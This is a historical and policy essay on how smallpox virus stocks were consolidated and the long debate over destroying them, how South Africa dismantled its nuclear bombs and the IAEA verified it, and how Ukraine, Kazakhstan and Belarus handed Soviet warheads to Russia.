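The figure of two laboratories counts only the stocks that the WHO knew about. The WHO could not search its members' laboratories, so the whole process depended on good faith, as Tucker points out in *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*. If a laboratory said it had the virus, the WHO could track the stock's transfer to Atlanta or ask for confirmation that it had been destroyed, but it had nothing to trace if a laboratory denied having any.

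Some of those answers were honest mistakes. Fenner and colleagues write that virologists in several laboratories found virus in their freezers after telling the WHO they had none. They destroyed it privately or took it to a WHO centre, so the true number of holders in 1975 was higher than 75. In 1979, more vials were found in a laboratory in California and, during a visit by a WHO commission, in one in Tanzania. Fenner and colleagues expected more such finds, because laboratories rarely empty their freezers completely and the people who remember what is in them retire.

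On 1 July 2014, staff preparing to move a Food and Drug Administration laboratory found vials labelled "variola" in a storage room. The room was on the US National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, according to Worthy News' *Vials of smallpox virus found where they shouldn’t have been*. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Smallpox vials from 1950s found in fda lab* reported that federal researchers believed the vials dated from the 1950s. Tests confirmed that they contained smallpox. If the date is right, the vials were about twenty years old when the WHO sent its letters, and they remained throughout the search on a government campus in one of the two countries that now host the approved stocks.

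Nobody caught smallpox from any of these vials. But the known finds include only those that somebody came across by chance, recognised and reported, so the total number of forgotten stocks could be much higher.

The survey also missed holders outside laboratories, but their virus did not last long without renewal. Variolators were traditional healers who protected people by infecting them with material from a smallpox patient, usually causing a milder illness. In parts of northern China they kept this material in sealed jars with honey, renewed it and passed it through unprotected family members each year to keep it potent. It caused outbreaks in the 1960s, the first of them about six years after the last reported cases in the area. The WHO learned of this only in 1984. By then it hardly mattered, because the virus rarely survives a year under such conditions. In Afghanistan, tests of variolators'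 material found live virus in one sample after nine months, but the virus in all the others had died long before that. A campaign need not find every holder if the stocks perish when nobody renews them, but frozen or freeze-dried virus can last for decades.

Secret weapons stocks were a more serious omission. In 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later took the name Ken Alibek, defected to the United States. According to Tucker's summary, he told the CIA that Soviet scientists had turned an especially deadly strain of smallpox into a strategic weapon during the Cold War, and that the state had stored several tons of it as a liquid. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such work, and hosted one of the WHO's two approved sites.

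In 1994 the Russian government moved the WHO-approved collection from Moscow to Vector, a research centre near Novosibirsk in Siberia, without asking the WHO first. There was reason to move it, because physical security in Moscow was poor and the country was in political turmoil. But Alibek said that Vector had been directly involved in turning smallpox into a weapon.

Nobody outside Russia knows what became of the Soviet weapons stock. *Box the Pox* (2024), a paper by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which advises on American policy, notes that the former Soviet Union never provided evidence that it had destroyed the whole stock. The CIA also gathered circumstantial evidence of undeclared virus in other countries, possibly including Iran, Iraq and North Korea. Tucker reports this as suspicion, and the evidence about Iraq deserves particular caution because American intelligence about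 that country's other weapons was badly wrong.

The consolidation worked well at reducing the danger that the WHO had set out to reduce. Laboratory infections killed three people in Britain between 1973 and 1978, and there has been no known case of smallpox anywhere since. Better containment and the end of most research on the virus also helped, but both were easier to achieve with two laboratories than with 75.

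Eradication made the virus useless to an ordinary laboratory, but it made a secret stock more valuable to anyone planning an attack, because countries stopped vaccinating. In 1970 a group of WHO consultants thought smallpox unlikely to be used in a large attack on countries that vaccinated regularly, because the vaccine was effective and easy to make. At the end of 1980, 52 of the WHO's 156 member states still vaccinated routinely, and by 1985 none did. Fenner and colleagues saw that populations were losing their immunity, but thought that health services could readily contain an outbreak because smallpox spreads fairly slowly. Writing in 2009, Tucker was less confident, and pointed to crowded cities, limited supplies of vaccine and doctors who had never seen the disease.

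### The plan to destroy the last stocks

The WHO did not originally intend to keep the two collections permanently. In March 1986 Fenner's committee recommended destroying all remaining virus in October 1987, if a further group of experts approved. By then, researchers had copied the DNA of five strains in bacteria, and the committee thought these copies were enough for diagnosis and as a record. The committee, which did not know about the Soviet weapons programme, also concluded that the WHO no longer needed its emergency reserve of smallpox vaccine.

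Successive deadlines for destroying the virus passed. In 1990 the committee proposed a deadline of the end of 1993, so that scientists could first sequence the complete DNA of representative strains. The sequencing ran late, and many scientists objected to destruction. In 1994 the committee voted unanimously to destroy the virus, and all but two members wanted to do so by June 1996. The United States supported that date at the WHO's executive board, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999), but the board and the assembly postponed destruction until June 1999.

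By January 1999 the committee had split. Five of its nine members voted for immediate destruction, two for destruction after a review in five years, and two for keeping the virus indefinitely. In May, weeks before the deadline, the assembly responded to American pressure by approving three years of research instead of destruction. India insisted on a clause that would end the work in 2002 unless the assembly voted to extend it. In 2002, shortly after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters in the United States, the assembly extended it. The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* resolution of that year authorised "further, temporary, retention" and left the date of destruction for later, and the assembly has not set one since.

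The best argument for keeping the virus is that the consolidation may have missed some stocks. If hidden stocks exist, destroying the two known ones would not remove the danger, might create a false sense of security, and would take away the material needed to test defences. Researchers can test a drug on related viruses, but a drug that works against them may not work against smallpox. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of cidofovir, an antiviral drug that protected monkeys from monkeypox if they received it within two days of exposure. That result did not prove that the drug would work against smallpox in humans.

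Live variola only partly solved that problem. In 1999 no animal developed a disease close enough to human smallpox to test treatments satisfactorily, so even researchers who had the virus could not show directly that a treatment would work in people. The research has nonetheless produced vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. Doctors have used antiviral drugs from the programme against mpox, formerly called monkeypox, as Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025) describes.

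Some scientists also objected to making any organism extinct on purpose. Fenner and colleagues dismissed this objection and thought the only question was whether science still needed the virus. They pointed out that the virus is inert in a vial and had lived naturally only in sick people.

Those who want to destroy the stocks argue that even a good laboratory can have an accident, and that locks do not stop an authorised scientist from walking out with a sample. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 were the work of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for decades at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. A complete ban would also let governments treat any possession of smallpox virus as a crime against humanity, which is difficult while two of them possess it legally. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, has repeatedly called for destruction.

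Hammond also argues that the collections belong to the international community, because many countries surrendered their virus to WHO centres under the assembly's resolutions, and that the assembly may therefore withdraw permission to keep them at any time. The paperwork is less clear. In 2007 the WHO surveyed states that had transferred their virus. Of the seven that responded, one said it still owned what it had sent, and the other six had either waived their rights or never addressed the matter in writing. Transfer had made it easier for these countries to give up the virus, but it did not settle who could decide what happened to it next.

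Both sides accept that secret stocks may exist, so they disagree about what the two legal collections are still good for. The Soviet case weakens the argument from a ban, because Moscow had already joined a treaty that prohibited its programme and continued the programme anyway. Such a government would be unlikely to hand over its virus because the laboratory in Atlanta had destroyed its own. The argument about accidents and insiders does not depend on anyone else's behaviour, and it gets stronger as the research achieves its aims. In 1995 advisers to the US government favoured destroying the virus eventually, after a research programme of three to five years. They said that if the work was not important enough to finish in that time, this would suggest that neither the research nor the virus was needed. The research programme that the assembly approved in 1999 is now in its twenty-eighth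 year.

Even if the two governments agreed to destroy their virus, nobody could confirm that they had destroyed all of it. Nuclear accounting works because uranium does not multiply, whereas every experiment with live smallpox virus makes more of it. An inventory of vials therefore cannot show whether someone has taken a sample and grown it elsewhere. Tucker reasons that a serious check would need short-notice inspections anywhere in the world, with no right to refuse, and that neither Russia nor the United States would be likely to accept them. Destruction may also become less final as laboratories learn to rebuild viruses from published DNA sequences.

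The inventory counts give little information about the collections. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine reported about 450 samples in Atlanta and 120 at Vector. Ten years later Tucker reported 451 samples of 229 strains in Atlanta, and 691 samples of 120 strains at Vector. Vector's figure probably rose because the earlier count was of strains and the later one was of vials, but an outsider can't be certain.

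### Inspections after the American withdrawal

Since 2007 the WHO has had a mandate to inspect both sites every two years, but the list in its *Variola virus repository safety inspections* shows that it has often been late. No inspection team visited Vector between February 2019 and October 2023, probably in part because of the Covid pandemic. Inspectors usually come after a laboratory has shut down and decontaminated for yearly maintenance, when they can enter rooms that would otherwise be hard to reach. This is a sensible way to look for safety faults such as a faulty air filter, but the inspections were not designed to find a second stock in another building and could not do so.

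Officially, the virus stays in the two laboratories. The committee that oversees the research advised by consensus that the WHO should keep it for work on smallpox and mpox, and the World Health Assembly endorsed this in 2024. The next review is due by 2029, according to the WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* page.

But the United States, one of the two hosts, has since left the WHO. The American government announced on 22 January 2026 that its withdrawal was complete, in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the Atlanta site. The announcement did not mention smallpox. It said that the United States would deal with the WHO only in a limited way, to carry out the withdrawal.

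In March, twenty US senators wrote a letter asking whether the United States would still recognise the WHO's authority over inspections of the virus stock in Atlanta, and how the CDC would find out whether Russia was meeting its obligations (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026). CDC staff had previously taken part in inspections of the Russian stock. The senators warned that if the United States ignored its commitments, Russia might do the same.

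The first inspection after the United States withdrew from the WHO went better than they had feared. WHO inspectors visited the Atlanta laboratory from 27 April to 1 May 2026, three months after the withdrawal. The WHO (2026) reported that they found nothing that needed immediate correction, but identified areas to strengthen and asked for a plan of action. The WHO had inspected Vector the previous November. Inspections have therefore continued for at least one round after a host country left the organization, perhaps because the United States also has an interest in continued inspections of the Siberian laboratory.

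The assembly now has less influence over the Atlanta collection. In May 2026 the United States was absent from the assembly for the first time, and it has lost its vote for 2027 because of unpaid dues, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. If the assembly does set a date for destruction in 2029, it may be asking a government that no longer considers itself a member to destroy a collection that other countries sent there for safekeeping.

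## How South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built

In 1983, while South Africa's health authorities were destroying their smallpox virus, its state arms company was secretly building nuclear weapons. By the end of 1989 the country had six bombs and had started a seventh, but two years later it had none. The IAEA later checked South Africa's account, so the case shows both how a country can give up nuclear weapons it built and how far outsiders can confirm that it has.

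### A small arsenal with an unclear purpose

South Africa mines uranium, and in the 1960s its scientists developed their own way of enriching it, partly in the hope of selling a more valuable product than ore. Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, gives the main insider's account. The first enrichment plant, the Y Plant, was at Valindaba near Pretoria. It produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978, broke down in August 1979 and did not produce any more until July 1981. It made the uranium for the bombs and a less enriched fuel for Safari, a research reactor that had lost its American supplier in 1976.

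Work on nuclear explosives began in 1971, officially for mining and construction. Participants disagree about when the aim became military. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, an annotated chronology by Barletta and Ellington (1999), records three dates: President F. W. de Klerk said as early as 1974, Stumpf said 1977, and officials of Armscor, the state arms company, said October 1978. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite found a test site in the Kalahari desert, and the government abandoned the site under pressure from the superpowers.

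In 1978 the government adopted a deterrent strategy with three stages. In the first, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If an enemy such as the Soviet-backed Cuban forces in Angola threatened South African territory, it would privately tell the United States and perhaps other powers about the weapons. If those powers still did not intervene, it would announce the weapons publicly or test one underground. The bombs were therefore meant mainly to influence Western governments rather than to attack targets in Angola. The strategy never went beyond the first stage.

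The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) dates the first bomb to 1979, the second to 1982 and the other four to between 1987 and 1989. All six were gun-type bombs, the simplest kind of nuclear weapon, and the first was suitable only for an underground demonstration. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) reports that a safety defect left the country without a usable weapon between 1982 and 1988. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, was the only member of the IAEA team with clearance to examine the designs. He found that the armed forces had shown little interest in the programme and had never specified how powerful the bombs should be, a detail they would have needed to plan an attack.

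In 1985, President P. W. Botha limited the arsenal to seven bombs. In retrospect, Stumpf sees this as possibly the first sign of a turnaround. But Armscor then began work on more advanced designs and built a new site for them. It planned to replace all seven bombs with improved versions by 2000. When de Klerk succeeded Botha in September 1989, the programme was more productive than it had ever been.

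### The order of the steps

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 1989 | De Klerk takes office and soon asks officials how to end the programme |
| November 1989 | A committee recommends dismantling the bombs, and de Klerk approves |
| 1 February 1990 | The Y Plant closes |
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk gives the order in writing |
| July 1990 | Dismantling begins |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
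| 5–6 September 1991 | The last bomb uranium returns from Armscor to the Atomic Energy Corporation |
| 16 September 1991 | The safeguards agreement with the IAEA takes effect |
| 30 October 1991 | South Africa declares its nuclear material |
| 17–23 March 1993 | De Klerk orders the destruction of the programme's documents, and officials carry it out |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament that the bombs had existed |

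Closing the plant first stopped the supply of new HEU, so the amount to be dealt with was fixed. Officials then spent about five months planning the dismantling. De Klerk chose to take the bombs apart one at a time, although removing half of every bomb before starting on the other halves would have disarmed the country sooner. His method kept a deterrent in place until the last bomb, leaving room for a change of mind. Wynand Mouton, the retired physicist who audited the work for de Klerk, also thought the slower method would help the staff accept the decision to disarm.

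South Africa had built its first bomb after the NPT's cut-off date, so it had to disarm before it could join. Dismantling was "essentially complete" by the end of June 1991, but some of the uranium stayed with Armscor for eight weeks after South Africa had joined. Stumpf's claim that the government had fully dismantled its deterrent before joining is therefore slightly too strong. Armscor returned this uranium ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. By then it had also decontaminated the bomb factory, so when inspectors gained the right to check South Africa's nuclear sites, the factory was legally an ordinary workshop.

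Neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreement obliged South Africa to say what it had used the uranium for, and it stayed silent for another twenty months. *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (Foreign Affairs, 1993) says the November 1989 committee advised secrecy because of the country's political transition and the harsh inspections the United Nations had imposed on Iraq. The inspections cannot have influenced the committee's advice in 1989, because they began in 1991, but they may have encouraged the government to stay silent later.

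Because South Africa dismantled its bombs in secret, de Klerk did not have to defend the decision in parliament or bargain over it with foreign governments, but no inspector ever saw an intact weapon.

Destroying documents involved a similar trade-off. Keeping bomb designs lets a state rearm faster, but destroying a programme's files also removes the evidence that the state has disarmed. South Africa destroyed most of the classified papers in the week before de Klerk's speech. When the IAEA team arrived, it asked for more papers to be destroyed and recommended keeping the rest for only three months, in case further questions came up. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recollections recorded for the American national laboratory PNNL, the team's leader, Demetrius Perricos, describes filling large trucks with the programme's papers and burning the papers in the desert. He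 accepts that nobody could guarantee that no copies survived.

The inspectors also had to decide when a bomb component counted as destroyed. One of their tests was that restoring the part should be no faster or cheaper than designing or building it again. They applied the same standard to the two Kalahari test shafts, which Armscor filled with sand and reinforced concrete in July 1993 while inspectors watched.

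### Why the government gave up its bombs

Stumpf says South Africa dismantled its bombs because the threat had receded. It had built them to deter Soviet-backed forces, and in December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, where they had numbered 50,000 at their peak. Namibia, which South Africa had ruled, was about to become independent.

The dates only partly support this explanation. The Foreign Affairs essay lists the collapse of the Soviet Union among the events that made the bombs superfluous, but the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, after South Africa had dismantled all of them. The last Cuban troops left Angola in May 1991, so de Klerk was acting on an expected withdrawal in November 1989. Botha's government had also kept building bombs for months after the Cuban agreement. It is also unclear how much the threat had mattered. *The Rise and Fall of the South African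 Bomb* (Liberman 2001), which is based on dozens of interviews with nuclear policymakers, concludes that the threat was remote and that nuclear weapons were of limited use against it. If the bombs had done little for the country's security, improved security is a weaker reason for giving them up.

The most direct evidence suggests that South Africa disarmed to rejoin the international community. According to a newspaper account cited by Barletta and Ellington, de Klerk told his senior advisers in September 1989 that the country would have to dismantle both apartheid and the nuclear programme to end its isolation. Joining the NPT also offered practical benefits, such as nuclear trade and a return to the IAEA's yearly conference, which had excluded South Africa in 1979.

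Foreign pressure had been strong for more than a decade without producing this result. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for Safari and kept the money South Africa had already paid. Later it refused to release uranium it had enriched for the Koeberg power station, but still demanded payment for the enrichment. Stumpf argues that such measures pushed South Africa towards the bomb and deprived Washington of what leverage it had. However, he was defending his own institution, and South Africa had approved both a nuclear explosive and a test site by 1974, before these sanctions began. He is more convincing on why the pressure failed to bring South Africa into the treaty. While apartheid lasted, he says, the government expected to remain an outcast even if it joined, but de Klerk's political reforms made membership worthwhile.

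A less flattering explanation is that the white government did not want the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, to inherit nuclear weapons. De Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC on 2 February 1990, the day after the Y Plant closed. The destruction of documents in 1993, a year before the first democratic election, also fits this explanation. Officials had little reason to admit this motive, least of all Stumpf, who in 1995 was working for a state corporation under President Nelson Mandela.

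The main evidence against this explanation is that the government kept its highly enriched uranium (HEU). A government determined to deny its successor the bomb would have had good reason to get rid of the uranium too, since it was the hardest part to replace. The ANC suspected that officials were trying to sell it abroad before the election. Foreign news reports claimed that an ANC government would sell it to Cuba or the Palestine Liberation Organization, and the ANC blamed the state's intelligence services for the story. In July 1993 Stumpf assured the ANC that the Atomic Energy Corporation would not sell the uranium during the transition, and the new government inherited it. The explanation could still be right, because de Klerk may have been willing to leave behind uranium under IAEA inspection but not finished bombs.

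The change of leader best explains the timing. Botha had approved the deterrent strategy as defence minister and confirmed it as president. De Klerk had no comparable ties to the armed forces or to the bomb, and soon after taking office he ordered a study of how to dismantle it. Liberman also finds that politicians made the decisive choices to arm and to disarm, which counts against explanations centred on the nuclear bureaucracy.

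That bureaucracy was also unusually easy to overrule. The programme employed about 400 people at a time and, by official figures, cost less than 0.5 percent of the defence budget, although the ANC doubted the figures. The armed forces had never much wanted the bombs, and because the programme was secret, no one else could organise to defend it.

Liberman finds some evidence for each of the theories he tests (security, bureaucratic politics and international pressure), but says their predictions overlap too much to decide between them from this case. The explanations are also hard to separate because several of them depend on de Klerk's plan to end apartheid, which made NPT membership valuable and an ANC government likely.

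### Rebuilding fifteen years of production

South Africa's October 1991 declaration of its nuclear material listed hundreds of kilograms of HEU. Inspectors could weigh and analyse the listed material, but the IAEA's General Conference had also asked whether the list was complete. To answer that, inspectors had to work out how much HEU the Y Plant had ever made.

The inspectors began with a balance for uranium-235. An enrichment plant moves atoms from one stream of uranium to another but does not create or destroy them, so

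uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses.

If the right-hand side comes to less than the left, some uranium-235 is missing, perhaps because someone has hidden some of the product.

Small errors in measuring the depleted uranium left over from enrichment can look like a missing bomb. In a hypothetical example, a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 720 kg of uranium-235, and its owner declares 200 kg of that in HEU. The depleted uranium should then contain the other 520 kg. If the owner's measurement of that amount is off by 5%, the balance is out by 26 kg, slightly more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg.

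South Africa's operators had measured their valuable HEU carefully but kept poor records of the depleted uranium, which they treated as nearly worthless. The depleted uranium filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the HEU did, but nobody had mixed the cylinders' contents or analysed them accurately. There was also uranium in waste. Perricos recalls thousands of drums on a hill full of cobras, where it was difficult to choose a properly random sample.

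The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the first report on the investigation, described an "apparent discrepancy" in the balance but did not give its size. It suggested that poor bookkeeping might be the cause, and said that the team had found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

The team also estimated how much HEU the plant could have made. It used records of which parts of the plant had been running, when they had stopped, what had gone in and, from 1980, how much electricity the plant had used. The inspectors reconstructed fifteen years of operation with hand calculators. They could account for chemical losses peculiar to this plant only because its engineers had written technical reports about them. To hide some HEU, a government would have had to falsify thousands of entries so that they agreed with one another and with the measured uranium.

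The team also checked the records for forgery. South Africa let it take samples of the documents, and agencies from several countries, including the American FBI, confirmed the age of the paper and ink. One inspector recalls trusting the records mainly because individual operators' habits became recognisable after a while and seemed impossible to fake.

Checking that South Africa had disarmed depended on luck. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep plant records for only five years, but the South African plants had kept many of theirs going back to the mid-1970s. The government destroyed the papers that would help someone build a bomb and kept most of those that showed how much uranium it had enriched. A state that destroyed both kinds would be much harder to check.

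By September 1993 the team had explained much of the discrepancy. The IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have produced about as much HEU as South Africa had declared. An audit traced the weapons uranium from the Atomic Energy Corporation to Armscor and back. The resolution of the IAEA General Conference only "takes note" of the report, though Stumpf and other writers describe the outcome as a positive verdict by the conference.

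Accounting for South Africa's uranium had nearly exposed the bomb programme before de Klerk disclosed it. Perricos says that the country had far more highly enriched uranium than it could have needed for the Safari reactor, and that the IAEA would have had to say so itself if de Klerk had not disclosed the programme.

Visits to suspicious sites had revealed much less. In 1992 inspectors at the Kalahari range found a corrugated metal building that their hosts described as an air force store and workshop. They correctly reported no evidence of nuclear testing there, since South Africa had never carried out its planned test. But Stumpf later disclosed that a corrugated iron shed stood over one of the two test shafts, so the inspectors had almost certainly stood on top of that shaft.

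De Klerk's announcement meant the inspectors also had to confirm that the bombs no longer existed. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* adds that they had to set up ways of detecting whether South Africa restarted its weapons program. They compared the serial numbers on surviving parts with the logbooks for each bomb, and the numbers matched. The records of the dismantling were brief handwritten lists, and there were none for the demonstration device. No one had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into the experimental models, because the staff had regarded it as ordinary metal.

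The uranium accounts also bear on whether South Africa tested a bomb in 1979. On 22 September that year, an American satellite detected a double flash over the South Atlantic. Several US intelligence agencies took it for a nuclear explosion, though a panel of outside scientists thought it probably was not one. South Africa was the chief suspect, but by the second half of 1979 the Y Plant had made only enough HEU for one device, which South Africa assembled that November and still had ten years later. Unless the plant's early records are badly wrong, the flash was not a South African bomb made with South African uranium.

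South Africa gave inspectors wide access but excluded two subjects, its foreign suppliers and the systems that would have delivered the bombs. Kelley thinks the inspectors could still reach a sound conclusion about the weapons. The limits left open who had helped South Africa, and whom South Africans might have helped in turn. He reports that in 1993 the former bomb factory was making magnets suitable for enrichment centrifuges, and this may have benefited the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which sold centrifuge technology abroad.

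International inspectors checked South Africa's nuclear programme, but Heinonen (2016) notes in *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* that they did not verify the end of its chemical and biological weapons programmes.

Some of the nuclear work took many years. According to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023), inspectors needed until 2012 to characterise some of the HEU waste. The IAEA stopped monitoring the old weapons equipment in 2004, by which time the machine tools were spread across ordinary industry. In 2010, nineteen years after the declaration, it formally concluded that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

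Researchers can no longer re-examine most of the evidence. The IAEA did not share the detailed findings even with its member states, and it lost the files in the late 1990s. It found some of them in 2008, but a clerk destroyed those. Kelley's first lesson for future inspectors is that nobody should destroy evidence before analysing it thoroughly.

### Staying disarmed with the uranium still there

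South Africa's reasons for disarming do not explain why it has stayed disarmed. De Klerk's government lost power in 1994, and its successors could have reconsidered the decision. In *Staying the course*, Pretorius (2024) uses the idea of path dependence, in which earlier steps make some later choices easier and others harder. On this view, disarmament is a process that a government has to keep choosing to continue. Pretorius argues that a mixture of drawbacks, benefits and norms led South African governments to continue disarming until they reached a stable point, and that they see little reason to go further.

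New laws and international commitments made it harder for South Africa to rearm. A 1993 law made it a crime for South Africans to help develop nuclear weapons. The country joined the groups of states that control nuclear exports, and in 1995 African governments finished drafting a treaty for a nuclear-weapon-free zone at Pelindaba, the research centre where South Africa had built its first bomb. In 2002 South Africa gave the IAEA wider inspection rights. A government that rearmed would have to break the law and its treaties, and would lose the trade and standing that disarmament had brought.

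Disarmament also became part of how the country presents itself. Mandela said that South Africa must never again use its scientists to make weapons of mass destruction. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa* quotes a deputy foreign minister, Alvin Botes, telling other African governments that his country's experience shows that nuclear weapons do not bring security. Building nuclear weapons again would therefore embarrass the government, though governments have reversed policy before despite embarrassment.

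At the stable point Pretorius describes, South Africa keeps its HEU. She writes that for South African policymakers, irreversible disarmament means taking the material out of military use and placing it under international safeguards, but not giving it up or losing the right to enrich more. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* confirms that South Africa still has HEU under IAEA inspection.

South Africa originally kept its highly enriched uranium (HEU) largely for commercial reasons. In 1993 the Atomic Energy Corporation estimated that selling the HEU would bring in a one-time 15 million rand, while using it to fuel the Safari reactor and make medical isotopes would bring in 400 to 500 million rand over ten years. The ANC also considered blending it down into power-station fuel, or selling it to another country for safekeeping and buying it back as needed. Kelley says South Africa has used the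 uranium peacefully to make isotopes ever since.

The remaining stock of highly enriched uranium (HEU) is the largest security gap in the reversal. Even 200 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment would amount to about seven significant quantities, and a state that already has this material can skip the slowest and most visible part of making a bomb. The IAEA would probably notice if South Africa diverted any of it, but detection would not necessarily prevent the diversion. Pretorius expects South Africa to give up the HEU and its claim to enrichment only as part of a wider move in which the nuclear-armed states also disarm.

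For most of the past thirty years South Africa had the right to enrich uranium but no working enrichment industry. Its second, larger enrichment plant, which made fuel for Koeberg, closed in March 1995 because it could not compete in an oversupplied market. The country may now start enriching again. World Nuclear News' *Joint venture to produce HALEU in South Africa* (2026) reported in October that the state nuclear company and a subsidiary of the American firm ASP Isotopes will build a test facility and then a commercial plant at Pelindaba. The plant will make high-assay low-enriched uranium, which is enriched to just under the HEU threshold and fuels newer kinds of reactor. Slabbert (2026), in *Ramokgopa to publish science-based case for new nuclear reactors*, reported in November that the government's energy plans include a return to nuclear fuel production.

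South Africa is entitled to build such a plant under the NPT, and nothing suggests that it wants another bomb. But enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. If South Africa builds the plant, it will be closer to being able to make new weapons material than at any time since it closed the Y Plant.

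## How Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up Soviet warheads

Unlike South Africa, which chose to build its bombs and later dismantled them, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus never chose to acquire nuclear weapons. When they became independent in 1991, they had thousands of Soviet warheads on their territory and had to work out who owned them and what to do with them. By the end of 1996, all of those warheads had gone to Russia.

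### The warheads in 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left some 29,000 nuclear weapons, more than two thirds of them in Russia (Budjeryn, 2022). Strategic weapons were carried by intercontinental missiles and long-range bombers that could reach the United States. Tactical weapons had shorter ranges and were meant for use on or near a battlefield. The table draws mainly on Budjeryn's *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, a history based on archives and interviews in the former Soviet Union and the United States, and on *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), an account by an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations.

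| Republic | Strategic warheads | Tactical warheads | Last tactical warheads left | Last strategic warheads left | Joined the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 1,900 | 2,500 to 2,600 | May 1992 | May 1996 | December 1994 |
| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 | No firm count | First half of 1992 | April 1995 | February 1994 |
| Belarus | 81 | More than 100 | Spring 1992 | November 1996 | July 1993 |

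Ukraine's 130 SS-19 missiles carried six warheads each and its 46 SS-24s carried ten each, for a total of 1,240. The rest of its strategic warheads were on cruise missiles for bombers, and counts of those range from 588 to more than 1,000. Even by the lowest count, Ukraine had the world's third-largest arsenal, bigger than those of Britain, France and China combined. Kazakhstan had 104 SS-18s, the largest Soviet missile, with up to ten warheads each. Belarus had only mobile missiles with one warhead each.

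The tactical weapons left first. The Soviet army had quietly begun moving them out of some outlying republics in the late 1980s, and the new states agreed in December 1991 to send the rest to Russia by July 1992. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, told a press conference in May 1992 that about half of Ukraine's had gone. The next day he said that all of them had, apart from those belonging to the disputed Black Sea Fleet. According to Pifer, either Kravchuk's defence ministry had not told him or the Russians had not told Ukraine.

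### Who could launch them

The Soviet Union had built its missile force as a single system, and the chains of command and the underground cables all led to Moscow. When the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, resigned on 25 December 1991, he handed the launch codes to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia. A few days later the new states made an agreement that gave the leaders of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus a veto, on paper, over any decision by Yeltsin to use nuclear weapons.

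It is less clear whether Ukraine ever had a physical veto. Pifer cites statements from Moscow and Kyiv that a launch from Ukraine eventually required orders from both Russian headquarters and the Ukrainian president. But Budjeryn describes an April 1992 meeting at which the director of a Ukrainian missile guidance design firm confirmed that Ukraine needed Russian consent to install the "blocking button" it wanted. Russia may have consented later, or the veto may have been only a promise.

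Ukraine steadily gained custody of the weapons. Bomber crews had sworn an oath to Ukraine by mid-1992, and the guards at the four central warhead stores had done so by mid-1993. The top missile commanders remained under their old Soviet oath until early 1994. For a time, Ukraine's president could block the removal of warheads guarded by Ukrainian soldiers, but he could not launch them.

Belarus, by contrast, transferred its three missile divisions to Russian jurisdiction in July 1992, and its head of state, Stanislav Shushkevich, later told parliament that "we have nothing to do with these weapons". Kazakhstan could not count on the officers at its missile bases, because most were Slavs with no particular loyalty to the new state.

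### What it would have taken to keep them

Shortly after independence, senior missile officers spent a day with Ukrainian officials going through what an independent nuclear force would require. Ukraine would have needed its own system to control and launch the missiles, and a supply of tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion and must be replaced as it decays. The warheads were delicate and lasted no more than 10 to 15 years. Ukraine had no test site or data from Soviet tests, so it could not be sure that ageing or rebuilt warheads would work. Pifer puts the likely cost at billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions, at a time when Ukraine's economy was shrinking fast.

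Ukraine had some advantages. Its factories had built the SS-24s and the SS-18s, and Russia depended on those factories to service its own SS-18s. The head of the missile design bureau thought Ukraine could trade this service for Russian maintenance of the warheads. But the SS-19s came from Russia, and many of the missiles and warheads would have reached the end of their service lives before 2000.

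In principle, a government with custody of the warheads could also have removed their uranium and plutonium and built simpler bombs. It would not have needed Russian codes, but it would have needed weapon designers and workshops, and the Soviet Union had kept its main weapon laboratories in Russia. No one knows for certain how long either route would have taken, because Ukraine never attempted one.

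Scholars and participants disagree about how close Ukraine was to having an independent nuclear arsenal. Budjeryn calls the inheritance "a generous starter package for any aspiring proliferator" and thinks Ukraine was better able than Kazakhstan or Belarus to take operational control. Högklint (2025), in *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance*, a paper for a Dutch security institute, also says that Ukraine could have turned the weapons into an independent programme. But Volodymyr Horbulin, who advised the next Ukrainian president on security, recalled that the country had neither the money nor the time.

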